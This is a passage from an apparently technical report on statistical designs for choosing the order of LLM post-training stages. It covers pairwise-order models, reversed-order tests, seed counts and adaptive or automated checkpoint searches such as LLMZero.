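A model with 26 parameters fits 26 scores exactly, so these scores can't be used to check whether it is correct. The model also predicts long recipes poorly. Its predicted difference between a five-stage order and its reverse is the sum of ten measured differences between pairs. If single runs have independent noise with standard deviation s, that sum has a standard error of s√20, or about 4.5s. Training both five-stage models once would measure the difference with a standard error of about 1.4s.

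### When pair effects do not add up

The pairwise-order model assumes that swapping two neighbouring stages has the same effect whatever comes before or after them. For three stages A, B and C, this means that

$$y_{ABC} - y_{BAC} = y_{CAB} - y_{CBA},$$

apart from noise. The left side swaps A and B before C, and the right side swaps them after C.

Forgetting could easily break this rule. Suppose safety training adds 10 points to a safety score only if it comes last, because any later stage erases its effect. The table shows the true scores and the best fit of the pairwise-order model to all 120 orders of the five interventions.

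| Position of safety training | True score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | −2 |
| Second | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 0 | 2 |
| Fourth | 0 | 4 |
| Last | 10 | 6 |

The model correctly predicts that safety training works best last, but it underestimates the benefit. It also predicts a 4-point gain for the fourth position, so a developer might put safety training there to make room for another stage at the end, and lose the whole gain.

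Voelkel expects interactions between pair effects to be common and suggests looking for the largest effects first, then testing interactions among those. Peng and colleagues allow the effect of a pair to fade as the two components get further apart, for example by dividing it by the distance between them. The orthogonal arrays work well under this version too. A 12-order array for five components had a D-efficiency of 0.985, so the developer doesn't need to know in advance how quickly the effects fade.

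A model with a separate effect for each intervention in each position would exactly fit the safety example, where only the last position matters, whereas fading with distance would not reproduce it. For five interventions, this model has 17 free parameters, so fitting it requires at least 17 orders. *Synthesis of Order-of-Addition Models*, an abstract from the ISI World Statistics Congress, lists simpler alternatives in which the score changes along a line or a curve with each component's position.

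#### A test using reversed orders

Running each order and its reverse directly tests the pairwise-order model. Reversing an order changes the sign of every $z_{ij}$, so all the order terms cancel in the average of the two scores. If the model is correct, every such average equals $\beta_0$ apart from noise.

Georgiou and colleagues choose which orders to run by starting from any order and swapping neighbours one at a time until it is completely reversed, with each pair swapping once. Running every order in this sequence except the last, along with its reverse, is enough to estimate every order term. For the example with SFT first, this gives six orders and their reverses. The last column shows the expected average if safety training helps only when it comes last.

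| Order after SFT | Reverse | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| DRSU | USRD | 0 |
| RDSU | USDR | 0 |
| RSDU | UDSR | 0 |
| RSUD | DUSR | 0 |
| SRUD | DURS | 5 |
| SURD | DRUS | 5 |

The pairwise-order model predicts six equal averages, but the last two are 5 points higher than the other four. If the standard deviation between runs is 2.5 points, as in the repeated runs of Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, the standard error of this difference is about 1.5 points, so a single run of each order would probably reveal the model's error. A developer who doesn't know in advance which averages will differ can test whether the six vary more than repeated runs with new seeds would explain.

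The design takes 37 stage runs with shared checkpoints. It estimates a pair's order effect less precisely than Voelkel's twelve orders do, with a standard error of s instead of 0.77s. However, its estimates use differences between an order and its reverse, so they stay correct under any departure that affects both equally. If SFT can go anywhere in the order, the method needs at least 20 runs.

Some departures cancel out in the averages because they have opposite signs in an order and its reverse. The developer should therefore also use the fitted model to predict the scores of a few orders that weren't in the design, then train models in those orders and compare their scores with the predictions.

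### How many seeds?

To detect a true difference d between two orders, when single runs have standard deviation s, a developer needs about

$$n \approx 2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\left(\frac{s}{d}\right)^2 \approx 16\left(\frac{s}{d}\right)^2$$

runs of each order. The value 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the difference is twice the standard deviation, four runs per order are enough. If it is half the standard deviation, the developer needs 64.

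For a difference of 0.05, the formula gives one run per order at the lowest standard deviation in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* and 37 at the highest. In practice, even the lowest standard deviation requires several runs, because the developer has to estimate s and the formula gives too few runs when samples are very small.

Sixteen repeats of the full tree, which has 325 stage runs, would take about 12 GPU-years. Even experiments with few interventions become large once they include repeats. Plaut studied only safety and helpfulness training, but used 480 training runs to cover the combinations of models, settings, sequences and seeds.

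A designed experiment uses the repeats more efficiently, because every run provides information about every pair. In the example with SFT first, measuring the six pairs separately would take about 192(s/d)² runs, while repeating Voelkel's twelve orders would take about 56(s/d)² if the pairwise-order model holds. When s equals d, those 56 runs amount to about five repeats of the design.

Choosing the best score from a large search also exaggerates how good the winning order is. If all 120 orders were equally good and the developer ran each once, independently, the highest score would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. With a standard deviation of 2 points, that is a lead of about 5 points from luck alone. The developer should therefore retrain the leading orders with new seeds and compare them using only the new scores.

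### Searching one step at a time

Once the developer has fitted a pairwise-order model, a computer can score all 326 recipes, or all 109,601, almost instantly. The pairwise preferences may form a cycle, though. For example, DPO might work better before reinforcement learning, reinforcement learning before safety training, and safety training before DPO. No order satisfies all three preferences, so the best order violates only the one with the smallest effect.

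An adaptive search uses each result to decide what to train next. Lin and Peng (2019), in *Order-of-addition experiments*, compare the ordering problem to bubble sort, an algorithm that repeatedly compares neighbouring items and swaps those in the wrong order. With SFT fixed first, sorting the other four interventions takes at most six comparisons.

Swaps near the end need fewer new stage runs to test because the stages before the swap don't have to be rerun. Swapping the last two of five stages takes two new stage runs, while swapping the two straight after SFT takes four. Noise is a bigger problem than in ordinary sorting, since each comparison may need many seeds. The search can also stop at an order that no single swap improves, even though a larger rearrangement would do better.

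A developer could also keep only the best checkpoint for each set of completed stages. After SFT, DPO and safety training, for example, the developer would continue from the highest-scoring checkpoint and discard those produced by other orders of the same three stages. This reduces stage runs from 325 to 80 for five interventions, and from 109,600 to 1,024 for eight.

The shortcut assumes that the checkpoint with the best score now is also the best starting point for later stages, which *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) gives reason to doubt. The researchers trained each base model on the same stages in four different orders, then applied an identical unlearning stage that targeted refusals. The models diverged unpredictably within a few iterations, including models that had performed similarly before unlearning. Keeping two or three checkpoints for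 each set of stages would reduce the risk of discarding the best starting point, but would take more compute.

#### Automated search

A limited literature search found no automated system that reorders the main stages of post-training. The closest is *LLMZero* by Fang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), which searches for the best sequence of settings within reinforcement learning. It uses GRPO throughout and changes settings such as the learning rate, the penalty for diverging from the reference model and the maximum response length.

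*LLMZero* builds a tree of checkpoints. At each step, a search algorithm chooses a checkpoint to continue from, balancing promising branches against unexplored ones. A language model examines the training curves and proposes new settings for the next phase. Every 15 minutes, another language-model agent compares the run with the best one so far and stops it if it looks unlikely to do better. Each new phase loads only the earlier model weights and starts with a fresh optimizer. The system keeps checkpoints small by storing LoRA adapters instead of full models.

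On a test of questions about scientific papers, the 4B Qwen3 model scored 31.6% before training, 39.0% with the best fixed settings from a grid search, and 42.6% with *LLMZero*. The *LLMZero* search took about 4,200 to 10,000 GPU-hours on each of four tasks. The full tree in the example, at 6,500 GPU-hours, falls within that range. Stopping runs early saved an estimated 40% to 60% of the computation.

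The same method could search over orders if it chose both the next stage and its settings at each step. But early stopping would be riskier, because a stage can lower a score and still prepare the model for a later one. For example, a system that evaluated Nemotron-Cascade's RLHF stage by its instruction-following score alone would have stopped it.

The bracket could help such a search choose which pairs to test first, since computing the bracket needs no full training runs. But the 82% to 92% accuracy that *Commutator Memory* cites applies only to small steps, so a developer shouldn't use the bracket to rule out an order.
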